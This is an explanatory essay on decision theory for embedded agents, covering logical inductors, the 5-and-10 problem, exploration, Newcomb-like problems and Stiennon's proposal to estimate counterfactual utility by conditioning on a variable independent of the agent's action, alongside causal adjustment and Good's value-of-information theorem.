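# Estimating counterfactual utility with a random variable that is independent of the agent's action

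## Why an agent has trouble valuing the actions it will not take

In decision theory, the usual rule is that an agent should estimate how good the outcome of each available action would be, then take the action with the highest estimate. Since the agent takes only one action, all its other estimates are about actions it doesn't take. An agent's *counterfactual expectation* for an action is its estimate of how good the outcome would be if it took that action, whether or not it does.

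The obvious way to estimate an action's utility is to average over the cases the agent thinks possible in which it takes that action. This can go wrong for an agent that knows a lot about itself, because its knowledge may already imply which action it will take. In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018), Nisan Stiennon proposed constructing a random variable that carries information about the outcome but none about the action, and conditioning on that variable instead. The idea came out of discussions with Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, who had encountered the problem in several forms in their own work.

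### Some terms from probability

An agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, and a random variable is any quantity whose value depends on which of these is actual. The agent's choice is a random variable, written A, and a is one possible action. Utility, U, is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. *Expected utility* is the average of U weighted by probability. For example, a ticket that gives a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 5.

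The *conditional expectation* E[U | A=a] is the same average over only those cases in which the action is a:

E[U | A=a] = Σ u · P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a), summed over the possible values u.

Suppose an agent takes an umbrella on 40 mornings out of 100, and its utility U averages 6 on those mornings and 8 on the other 60. Then E[U | A=umbrella] is 6. Taking the umbrella appears to lower utility by 2 points, but the more likely explanation is that the agent takes it when it looks like rain.

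Two variables are *statistically independent* when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged, so that P(A=a and Y=y) = P(A=a) · P(Y=y) for every pair of values. Two separate tosses of a coin are independent; the umbrella and the weather are not. *Mutual information* measures the distance from independence. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other,

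I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) · log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x)·P(y)) ],

and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A fair toss and an honest report of it share one bit. A fair toss and a report made at random share none.

### Conditioning on an action the agent has ruled out

The conditional expectation has P(A=a) in its denominator. If the agent is certain that it will not do a, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the expectation is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment takes exactly one action, so an accurate enough description of the world gives every other action probability zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this problem is hard to avoid for an agent with standard Bayesian beliefs. Probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth,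 and the output of a known program is a logical truth, so such an agent should know its action before it has finished choosing if it knows its own source code.

If an agent is slightly uncertain about which action it will take, the expected utility of each action is defined but can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. Conditional on the better action, the agent is damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. Because its estimate for the better action includes all of that harm, it keeps choosing the worse one. The agent's beliefs do link the better action to damage, but the damage is a possible cause of the action, and the agent needs to estimate the action's effects.

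Small probabilities also magnify ordinary errors, a point that *Musings on Exploration* (2018) takes from a theorem about efficient estimators. The estimate is a ratio with the action's probability in the denominator, so an error of 0.01 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.02 if the action has probability one half, and an error of 10 if it has probability one in a thousand.

### Logical inductors and the 5-and-10 problem

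Real reasoners do not know every logical truth, so we might expect them to avoid this problem. Testing this requires an account of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) provides one, modelled on a stock market.

Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the sentence's probability, so a sentence at 50% trades at 50 cents. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A slow deductive process emits theorems as they trade. The prices over time form a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no such trader can make unbounded profits while risking only a finite amount.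 *Logical Induction* also shows how to compute such prices. For any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades, so the algorithm merges a growing list of traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

This single condition implies that, for large n, a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit of π is a 7, provided that no efficient method predicts the digit better. It also implies that the inductor eventually has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical, that its guarantees hold only in the long run, and that it is not a procedure for making decisions. Below, Pₙ stands for the inductor's prices at stage n and Eₙ for expectations computed from them.

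*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to make a simple decision. At each stage the agent outputs either 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it outputs. It compares the inductor's estimates Eₙ[U | A=5] and Eₙ[U | A=10] and outputs the number with the higher estimate. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors the agent keeps outputting 5, even though outputting 10 would give it more utility.

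The problem comes from how conditional contracts settle. A bet on U conditional on A=10 pays according to U if the agent outputs 10. If the agent outputs 5, the market cancels the bet and returns the stake. Suppose one trader in an inductor starts with most of the money. At each stage, it uses that money to keep the estimated utility of outputting 5 at its true value, 5, and the estimated utility of outputting 10 at a false, low value, such as 0. No other trader has enough money to move either price, so the agent outputs 5. The market then settles the contracts conditional on 5, which were accurately priced, and cancels those conditional on 10. The wealthy trader loses nothing and does the same at the next stage. A rival that bets on the truth about 10 gains nothing, because the market cancels its contracts too. The false price can therefore last forever without violating the rule against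 unbounded profits.

A reader of the post suggested giving new money, before each decision, to traders who bet that every action has at least a small probability. That would raise the price of "the agent outputs 10" without making the agent output it, and the wealthy trader loses money only when the agent does output 10. Another commenter pointed out that an inductor can easily solve this particular problem if it respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved, since a short proof connects the action with the payoff. The example stands in for decisions where no such proof can be found. It is also a worst case that assumes the wealthy trader from the start, and the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse in any other way.

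Agents that rely on proof alone have the same trouble. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", takes the $5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If it had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the second because a conditional with a false premise counts as true in logic. The agent can thus prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove this of a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself, so an agent with enough time finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call a conclusion like "if I take the $10 I get 0" a *spurious counterfactual*, and giving the agent more time to think does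 not prevent it.

### Exploration as the repair

False estimates survive in Garrabrant's example because the agent never tests them. The standard fix is *exploration*, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability ε regardless of its estimates. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant note that if it could tell it was not about to explore, it could treat ordinary rounds as a separate case and apply nothing it had learned from exploring.

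In a logical inductor, the unpredictability comes from a self-referential sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below ε. The agent explores when this sentence is true. Traders would profit by buying the sentence if its price stayed below ε and by selling it if the price stayed above, so the price settles around ε. No polynomial-time trader can predict whether the sentence is true much better than by assigning it a probability of about ε.

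Once the agent sometimes outputs 10, the market has to settle the contracts conditional on 10, and the wealthy trader loses money on its false price each time. Garrabrant's agent then converges to outputting 10 on all but a small fraction of rounds, bounded by ε.

An agent built to explore will sometimes do what it believes to be a mistake, and some mistakes can't be undone. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting one's own source code with random bits, and predicts that a capable agent would remove its own exploration step. A commenter replied that an agent could learn most lessons without experiencing them itself, since a very large agent can simulate a somewhat smaller one facing the same choice and see how it fares. That helps with one-off decisions, but the usual construction still needs infinitely many exploration steps over the whole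 sequence of agents. The agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) instead tests each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose promised rewards it receives. If one option always guarantees a payoff of at least l, this agent learns to obtain at least l, which is enough to get the 10.

### Newcomb's problem and the limits of exploration

Garrabrant's larger worry is that the world may respond differently to an exploring agent's action depending on whether the agent took it because it had the highest estimate or because the exploration step fired. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code. Exploration gathers data only on thefts that come from a rare random impulse. Such a theft may be impossible to foresee and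 is therefore profitable, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled habit of stealing.

The standard example of a world that responds to predictions of an agent's action is *Newcomb's problem*, which goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. A predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Taking only the opaque box is called *one-boxing*, and taking both is called *two-boxing*. If the predictor is accurate, one-boxers usually get $1,000,000. But the boxes are already filled when the agent chooses, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. An evidential agent, which ranks actions by E[U | A=a], is commonly said to one-box, because one-boxing is evidence that the opaque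 box contains $1,000,000.

An evidential agent built on a logical inductor turns out to two-box when the predictor knows no more about the agent than the agent does. Let A=1 stand for one-boxing and A=2 for two-boxing. The predictor consults the same inductor as the agent and fills the opaque box with probability equal to Pₙ(A=1). Let the full opaque box be worth 10 and let one-boxing cost 1, for the small box left behind. Then

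U = 10·Pₙ(A=1) − 1 if the agent one-boxes, and U = 10·Pₙ(A=1) if it two-boxes.

The proof that the agent two-boxes relies on exploration, which keeps the probability of both actions above zero. Both conditional expectations are then defined, and the market settles contracts on both often enough for the estimates to become accurate. The quantity p = Pₙ(A=1) is one of the inductor's own prices, and a logical inductor learns what its own prices are. Conditioning on either action therefore does not change the estimate of p. The estimates for one-boxing and two-boxing approach 10p − 1 and 10p, so the estimate for two-boxing is higher by 1 whatever p is. From some stage on, the agent takes both boxes whenever it does not explore. The inductor learns this too, and p falls to the small rate at which exploration picks one box.

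| p, the probability of one-boxing | Estimate for one-boxing | Estimate for two-boxing | Average payoff at this p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.50 |
| 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The last column is p(10p − 1) + (1 − p)·10p, which equals 9p. An agent that one-boxed as reliably as exploration allows would collect nearly 9. This agent gains 1 at every comparison, yet its payoff drifts to near 0. A defender of two-boxing may answer that each individual choice was correct, since p was already fixed when the agent made it. That dispute depends on the difference between statistical and causal independence. The drift occurs on either view, and the agent will not discover it by exploring more, because an exploring round never changes p.

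If the predictor knew the action, U would be 9 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and the same agent would one-box. It two-boxes because it has access to the prediction as a number that its own action does not affect. Garrabrant draws the same conclusion for the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each do better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating with an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so it does better when it defects. It learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect defection.

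Ordinary reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) showed that, in Newcomb-like problems, learners that estimate a value for each action can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. Reliable one-boxing is not ratifiable in the example above, because when p is close to 1, two-boxing brings 10 and one-boxing 9.

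### When the agent can compute the prediction

Greater computing power can hurt an agent here. In the problem known as *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor will say before choosing. The predictor still reasons well enough to foresee the agent's choice. Gary Drescher is credited with the informal argument and Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), which proves that the extra power can hurt agents that search for proofs.

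The agent there reasons in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor uses the stronger axioms of set theory but only searches proofs up to a fixed length. Because that search is finite, the agent can reproduce it and learn whether the predictor filled the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and two-boxes. If the box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and still two-boxes. The predictor can follow this argument, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the proof systems are swapped, so that the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited search, the agent can prove that the predictor will be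 right about one-boxing without first finding out what the prediction is. It then one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

With logical inductors the difference between the two players reduces to running time, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. Stiennon writes the problem as

Uₙ = 1,000,000 · Pₙ₋₁(A=1) + 1,000 if the agent two-boxes,

with the second term absent if it one-boxes. The predictor stops one stage before the agent does. At stage n the agent can look up Pₙ₋₁(A=1). If that price is close to 1, data from ordinary exploration put one-boxing at about 1,000,000 and two-boxing at about 1,001,000. The agent two-boxes, the price cannot stay close to 1, and the payoff falls towards 1,000.

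### Exploring from an earlier stage

Ordinary exploration teaches an agent what happens when it takes an action nobody predicted. Demski (2017), in *Predictable Exploration*, asked how the agent might instead learn what happens when it takes an action reliably and others can predict it. This seems self-defeating at first, because if the agent can foresee its own exploration, it again knows its action, and its conditional expectations for the other actions are as poor as before.

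Demski avoids this problem by having the agent decide using the same inductor's beliefs from an earlier stage, k. An agent using stage-k beliefs cannot predict exploration that is random relative to stage k, but a predictor that runs for longer than k can predict it perfectly. Stiennon specifies an agent based on this idea, with k much smaller than n and early enough that Pₖ still gives two-boxing a substantial probability. A self-referential sentence priced at stage k determines whether the agent explores. If it does, a second one, priced near one half, determines the action. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated utility. It uses Eₙ for these estimates, except when an action's probability under Pₙ is below a small threshold δ, in which case it uses Eₖ[U | A=a and the agent explores].

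Suppose this agent one-boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor expects this, so the estimate for one-boxing is about 1,000,000. The estimate for two-boxing now comes from stage k, supposing that the agent explores and that the exploration picks both boxes. By stage n−1 the predictor has worked out the exploration sentences, so in that case it predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, which makes the estimate about 1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, as it supposed it would.

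Stage k has to come before the predictor's stage, but late enough for the inductor's beliefs to be useful. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) has the early stage choose a whole policy, a program that takes the later market state as input and returns an action. This handles Agent Simulates Predictor and several related problems, but Demski calls it "just a dirty trick" because it gives the agent no way to determine how early the early stage should be. Martín Soto, commenting on the post, doubts that any general answer exists, because "too early" and "too late" just mean that the agent has taken in too little or too much information. The set of all functions from market states to actions is also far too large for an inductor to weigh, so someone has to decide beforehand which later facts a policy may respond to.

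An agent that compares single actions, as Stiennon's does, has trouble even when k is well placed. For example, the payoff might include a bonus of 1,000,000 for two-boxing when a certain sentence X is true. X is true exactly when its own price at stage n−1 is below one half, so it is effectively a fair coin flip to the predictor. One stage later, the agent can see whether X is true. The best plan is to two-box when X is true and one-box when it is false, which averages 1,000,500, slightly more than always one-boxing.

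Suppose that the agent follows this plan and the predictor knows it. Then Pₙ₋₁(A=1) is one half. On a round where X is false, the agent's estimate for one-boxing is half of 1,000,000, or 500,000. The agent is sure not to two-box on such a round, so its estimate for two-boxing comes from stage k. As estimated at that stage, the predictor would foresee the two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty, the small box would bring 1,000, and X would be true with probability one half, which adds 500,000. The estimate for two-boxing is therefore 501,000, which is 1,000 more than the estimate for one-boxing, and this contradicts the assumption that the agent follows the plan.

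With X false, two-boxing in plain view of the predictor is worth 1,000. The figure borrowed from stage k is 500,000 too high because it averages over whether X is true, which the agent already knows. Stage-n beliefs include that knowledge, but they also include the agent's near-certainty that it is about to one-box, so the estimate for two-boxing would again depend on an event with almost no probability. The estimate requires beliefs that leave the agent's action open, and the stage-k beliefs that do so also leave the state of the world open.

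## What independence buys: an estimate that uses information and stays unbiased

Stiennon's remedy in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* is to keep the stage-k beliefs and add only what the agent has since learned about the bonus for two-boxing. This works if, in the stage-k beliefs, the bonus is independent of the action that exploration picks.

If the agent learns that the bonus does not apply, it expects to one-box, and it keeps its stage-n estimate of 500,000 for that action, which reflects the predictor's even odds between the two actions. Its estimate for two-boxing comes from supposing at stage k that it explores, two-boxes and gets no bonus. That estimate is 1,000, the value of the small box, so the agent one-boxes, as the best plan requires. If the agent learns that the bonus does apply, it expects to two-box, and its stage-n estimate for two-boxing is 1,501,000 (500,000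 from the opaque box, 1,000 from the small one and the bonus of 1,000,000). The estimate for one-boxing now comes from stage k and is 1,000,000, because a predictor that foresees one-boxing fills the opaque box. The agent therefore two-boxes, which resolves the contradiction.

In general, let Y be a variable that carries information about the outcome and is independent of the action A. Having learned that Y=y, the agent values action a at

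E[U | A=a, Y=y],

which is the average utility over the cases in which it takes a and Y has the observed value. Stiennon calls this kind of estimate more accurate than one that ignores Y, and also unbiased. (Stiennon later wrote that the post has major flaws, but those concern how to construct Y.)

### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if it averages to its target. The target here is E[U | A=a], the conditional expectation that ignores Y. We can always split that expectation according to the value of Y:

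E[U | A=a] = Σ P(y|a) · E[U | A=a, Y=y], summed over the values y.

The weights P(y|a) are the probabilities of each y among the cases in which the agent takes a. But an agent that has yet to learn Y expects to see y with probability P(y), so its future estimates for a average to

Σ P(y) · E[U | A=a, Y=y].

If Y is independent of A, then P(y|a) = P(y) for every y and the two sums are equal. That is the whole proof. If Y is not independent of A, subtracting the first sum from the second gives the exact bias:

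bias = Σ [P(y) − P(y|a)] · E[U | A=a, Y=y].

The differences in brackets add up to zero, so the bias also disappears if a is worth the same whatever the value of Y. For there to be a bias, Y has to reveal something about the action and something about how well the action turns out. (Bounding the bias when Y is nearly independent of A takes some further inequalities.)

Bayes' rule shows which way the bias goes. Since P(y|a) = P(y) · P(a|y) / P(a), the bias equals

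−Cov( P(a|Y), E[U | A=a, Y] ) / P(a),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If the agent is more likely to take a in the cases where a pays well, then the average weighted by P(y) is lower than E[U | A=a].

Conditioning on an unrelated coin toss introduces no bias, because the toss is independent of the action, but it also leaves every estimate unchanged. Y is useful only if the estimates E[U | A=a, Y=y] vary with y. When Y is independent of A, the variance of those estimates equals the amount by which learning Y lowers the expected squared error in predicting the utility of a.

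### Every action stays possible

Independence also protects the agent from conditioning on an event of probability zero. *Positivity* is the requirement that an action keep a non-zero probability given every value of Y. Under independence,

P(a|y) = P(a and y) / P(y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(y) = P(a).

Because Y is independent of the agent's action, learning Y doesn't change the probability the agent gives to action a. So if that probability is nonzero, E[U | A=a, Y=y] is defined for every y that can occur.

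Ordinary information comes with no such guarantee. Suppose an agent always takes its umbrella when the forecast is rain. Given that forecast, the probability that it goes without the umbrella is zero, so there are no cases to average over. The same problem arises in medicine. If doctors gave a new heart to every patient in critical condition, the data would include no cases of such patients going without one. The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes trials that avoid this problem. A patient's chance of treatment depends on how ill the patient is, but each treatment has a positive probability at every level of illness.

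Independence does not ensure positivity when P(a) is zero, because P(a|y) is then zero too. The agent still needs exploration, or beliefs from a time when its action was open. The estimates also become harder to learn from data as Y becomes more detailed, because the probability of seeing a together with a given y is P(a) · P(y). If the agent takes action a in one of every hundred rounds and Y has ten equally likely values, then 1,000 rounds contain on average one case of a for each value. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) warn in *The Effects of Interventions* that any method that estimates separately within each group has the same problem, since with dozens of variables a group may contain too few samples for a reliable estimate.

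### Choosing a route after learning the weather

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes to work. It rains with probability 0.3, and the agent believes the rain is independent of the route it takes.

| | Dry (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route a | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Route b | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Better route for the weather | 10 | 5 | 8.5 |

Without a forecast, the agent takes route a and gets 7.6 on average. If it learns the weather first, its estimate becomes 10 or 2 for route a and 6 or 5 for route b, but the averages of these estimates remain 7.6 and 5.7. Route b is better in the rain, so the agent switches to it on rainy days. It gains 3 on those days, which are three in ten, and its average rises to 8.5. If the figures in the table are the exact payoffs, learning the weather reduces the expected squared error of the prediction by 13.44 for route a and only 0.21 for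 route b, because the weather affects route a much more.

The gain from 7.6 to 8.5 is an instance of a general theorem. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the best-known proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson gave a similar argument in 1931. For an agent that values actions by conditional expectation, the proof takes one line:

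Σ P(y) · maxₐ E[U | a, y] ≥ maxₐ Σ P(y) · E[U | a, y] = maxₐ E[U | a].

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns Y before choosing, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses now. The inequality holds because, for each value of Y, the best action given that value is at least as good as the action that is best overall. It is strict if learning Y would sometimes make another action strictly better than the best overall action. The final equality is the unbiasedness identity, so it depends on Y being independent of A.

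Good worked in L. J. Savage's decision theory, where the probabilities of the states of the world don't vary with the act, so the last step of his argument follows automatically. That step can fail for an evidential agent, as Skyrms illustrates with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about agents who look. Whatever an evidential agent sees, it will prefer to take both boxes. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so the agent refuses to look even though looking is free.

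*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows where the calculation goes wrong in this case. Suppose the agent is convinced that it will refuse to look and will take only the opaque box. It is then nearly certain that the box is full. If it uses that probability to calculate the value of looking, it gets almost $1,001,000, since it would take both boxes on seeing the full one. That is wrong because the predictor would have foreseen that the agent would look and take both, and would have left the opaque box empty. The calculation is right only if each thing the agent might see is as likely when it looks as when it chooses without looking.

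Even a harmless fact can fail this test because of how the agent learns it. In another of the post's examples, an agent may look out of the window to see whether it is raining before it takes either a black box or a white one. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if it predicted that the agent wouldn't. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely and, as a causal decision theorist, takes the contents of the boxes as fixed. Without looking, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which has an expected payoff of only $0.50 under the agent's original probabilities. The rain has nothing to do with the money, but by looking, the agent also learns that it has looked. So the independence condition has to cover everything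 the agent learns, including the fact that it looked.

In the commuting example, by contrast, hearing the forecast changes neither the weather nor the roads. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the general formula for the value of such a policy, using the example of a doctor who gives a drug only to patients with a temperature above some level. The formula averages the effect of the chosen treatment at each temperature, weighted by how common that temperature is. The policy doesn't change these weights, because the temperature comes before the treatment, just as the rain comes before the choice of route. The weights stay the same even though the agent's route now depends on the weather, and the two will therefore no longer be independent in the data it gathers from then on.

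### When the variable depends on the choice

Now let W be a binary variable that depends on the agent's choice. The agent takes route a with probability 0.8. W equals 1 with probability 0.1 when the agent takes a, and with probability 0.6 when it takes b. Over 100 mornings, this gives the following counts.

| | W=1 | W=0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Agent takes b | 12 | 8 | 20 |
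| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Route a is worth 2 if W=1 and 10 if W=0. On the 80 mornings when the agent takes a, its average value is 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.2. If we instead weight by how common each value of W is over all 100 mornings, the average is 0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · 10 = 8.4. The difference is the bias from the formula above, (0.2 − 0.1) · 2 + (0.8 − 0.9) · 10 = −0.8.

Neither number is right in every situation. The agent wants to know what route a would bring if it took that route, and the table alone doesn't determine that.

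Suppose W=1 means there is a traffic jam on route a, and the agent hears about jams on the radio before it leaves. It takes a on 90% of clear mornings and on only 40% of mornings with a jam. The figure of 9.2 then overstates how good route a is, because the agent mostly avoids it when there is a jam. If the agent took a every morning, it would meet a jam on 20 mornings out of 100 and average 8.4.

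Suppose instead that W=1 means the agent arrives late, which happens on 10% of the mornings when it takes route a and 60% of those when it takes route b. An agent that took route a every morning would be late 10% of the time and average 9.2. The figure of 8.4 is too low because it counts late arrivals caused by route b against route a.

Judea Pearl's theory of causation gives a general rule for such cases. It represents causes by a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell write do(A=a) for an intervention that sets the action to a from outside, and they represent the intervention by deleting every arrow that points into A. In the traffic-jam case, this removes the arrow from W to A and changes nothing else. Jams remain as common as before, and route a is worth as much as before in each kind of traffic. Since W and A are independent once the arrow is gone,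 the average utility under the intervention is

E[U | do(A=a)] = Σ P(w) · E[U | A=a, W=w].

This is the *adjustment formula*, and here it gives 8.4. It is correct for any set of variables that meets the *back-door criterion*, which requires that no variable in the set is an effect of the action and that together the variables block every path between the action and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. Such a path can make the action and the outcome vary together without one causing the other. If W is the only common cause in the traffic-jam case, the only such path runs from A back to W and on to U, so adjusting for W is enough.

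The correction can reverse a conclusion. In one of the book's examples, 78% of the people who took a drug recovered, against 83% of those who didn't. But men recovered more often with the drug than without it (93% against 87%), and so did women (73% against 69%). The drug looked worse overall because women took it much more often than men and recovered less often whether they took it or not. Adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83% if everyone takes the drug and 78% if no one does.

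When W is an effect of the action, as in the case of late arrival, it fails the back-door criterion. If nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome, no arrow points into A, so the intervention deletes nothing and E[U | do(A=a)] equals E[U | A=a], or 9.2. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure, where adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment would give the wrong answer. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) discusses this kind of mistake as "bad control", in which adding a variable to an analysis biases the estimate of the effect.

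The agent might take route a mainly on mornings when it is well rested, and being rested might improve its day on any route. Then neither 9.2 nor 8.4 would be the causal value, and the agent would also have to adjust for its sleep.

Weighting each morning on which the agent took a by 1/P(a|w) also gives 8.4. The 8 mornings with a jam get a weight of 2.5 each and stand for 20 mornings, and the 72 clear mornings get a weight of 1/0.9 each and stand for 80. In the reweighted data, W is independent of the action. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, likewise writes the effect of an intervention as the probability of each case divided by the probability of the action given its past. This division is impossible if P(a|w) is zero, which again shows why positivity matters.

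An agent using a logical inductor may have no causal graph. Stiennon's later post *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* notes that logical induction supplies only a joint distribution, like the table above. If a variable is independent of the action, P(y) and P(y|a) are equal, so the agent does not have to choose between them as weights.

### Randomising the action or constructing the variable

The usual way to make an action independent of other things is to randomise it. In a controlled trial, a coin toss determines who gets the treatment, and the toss is independent of everything already fixed about the patients. *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary trial in which 30% of treated patients die and 60% of untreated ones. If the research assistants had mixed up the two groups and treated the wrong one, the death rates for treated and untreated patients would still have been 30% and 60%, because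 chance alone determined who was in which group. How a patient would fare under treatment, like the patient's genes, is fixed before the coin toss, so the toss is independent of it even though nobody can observe it in advance. The average outcome among treated patients is therefore the average that would result from treating everyone.

This depends on giving everyone the same chance of treatment. In another of the textbook's examples, surgeons give new hearts to a random 75% of patients in critical condition and a random 50% of the rest. Of the 13 who receive a heart, 7 die, compared with 3 of the 7 who do not, so the operation looks harmful. But 69% of those who received a heart were in critical condition, compared with 43% of those who did not. With or without a transplant, the death rate is two thirds among critical patients and a quarter among the others. Weighting these rates by the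 60% of patients who were critical and the 40% who weren't gives a death rate of 50% either way, so the transplant makes no difference.

Stiennon's proposal achieves independence by changing the agent's information, so the agent never has to act at random. The agent starts with an informative variable X, which may reveal its action A, and uses it to construct a variable Y that does not. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives one precise version of the requirement, in which Y must be independent of A but the agent must be able to recover X from Y and A together. Once the agent supposes a particular action, Y therefore gives it all the information about the outcome that X did.

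A constructed variable guarantees less than a coin flip. Choosing the action by coin flip makes it independent of everything fixed beforehand, including factors nobody has thought of. Construction makes only one variable independent of the action, and only according to one set of beliefs. The agent in the earlier example would take the better of two actions only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. If a coin chose its action, it would often take the better one with its circuits intact and could learn what that action is worth. If the agent instead conditioned on a constructed Y, its estimates for the better action would be unbiased for E[U | A=a], which is the wrong quantity because it still includes the damage.

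Stiennon's agent therefore uses both methods. The exploration that the agent foresees at stage k randomises the action and supplies the target, and the constructed variable adds what the agent has learned since that stage.

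## Statistical and causal independence in Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists required an agent's acts to be independent of the facts it averages over long before Stiennon proposed constructing a variable to provide that independence. In the framework of L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a decision problem is a table with a row for each act, a column for each possible state of the world, and an outcome in each cell. An act's expected utility is the average utility of the outcomes in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the states, which are the same for every act. This gives sensible results only if the states are independent of the acts.

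The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who ignores this requirement. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it, so there is no point in studying. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities in a version of the example.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
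| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. But the student expects to pass with probability 0.9 after studying and only 0.2 otherwise, so passing and failing should be weighted differently for each act. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) therefore weights each state by its probability given the act. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6.

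We can also keep Savage's rule and choose better columns. Suppose studying never causes anyone to fail. Then the student will pass either way (probability 0.2), pass only by studying (0.7), or fail either way (0.1). If the choice to study has no bearing on which of these is true, both rows can use the same weights. The expected utility of studying is 0.2 · 1 + 0.7 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 · 5 + 0.7 · (−2) + 0.1 · (−2) = −0.6, as before.

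### Two readings of the requirement

The textbook distinguishes statistical independence from logical and causal independence. A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible, and causally independent if the act does not affect whether the state holds. Passing is logically independent of studying, since some people fail after studying and others pass without it, but it depends on studying both causally and statistically.

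Logical independence is clearly not enough. Decision theorists disagree about whether to require statistical independence, which gives *evidential decision theory*, or causal independence, which gives *causal decision theory*.

On the evidential reading, P(s|a) = P(s) for every state, so Savage's average and Jeffrey's both equal E[U | A=a]. This identity makes Stiennon's estimate unbiased. It also means that an evidential agent does not need independent states, because Jeffrey's weights give the right answer for any list of states that, together with the acts, determines everything the agent cares about. Independence matters once the agent learns which state holds and compares its acts given that state.

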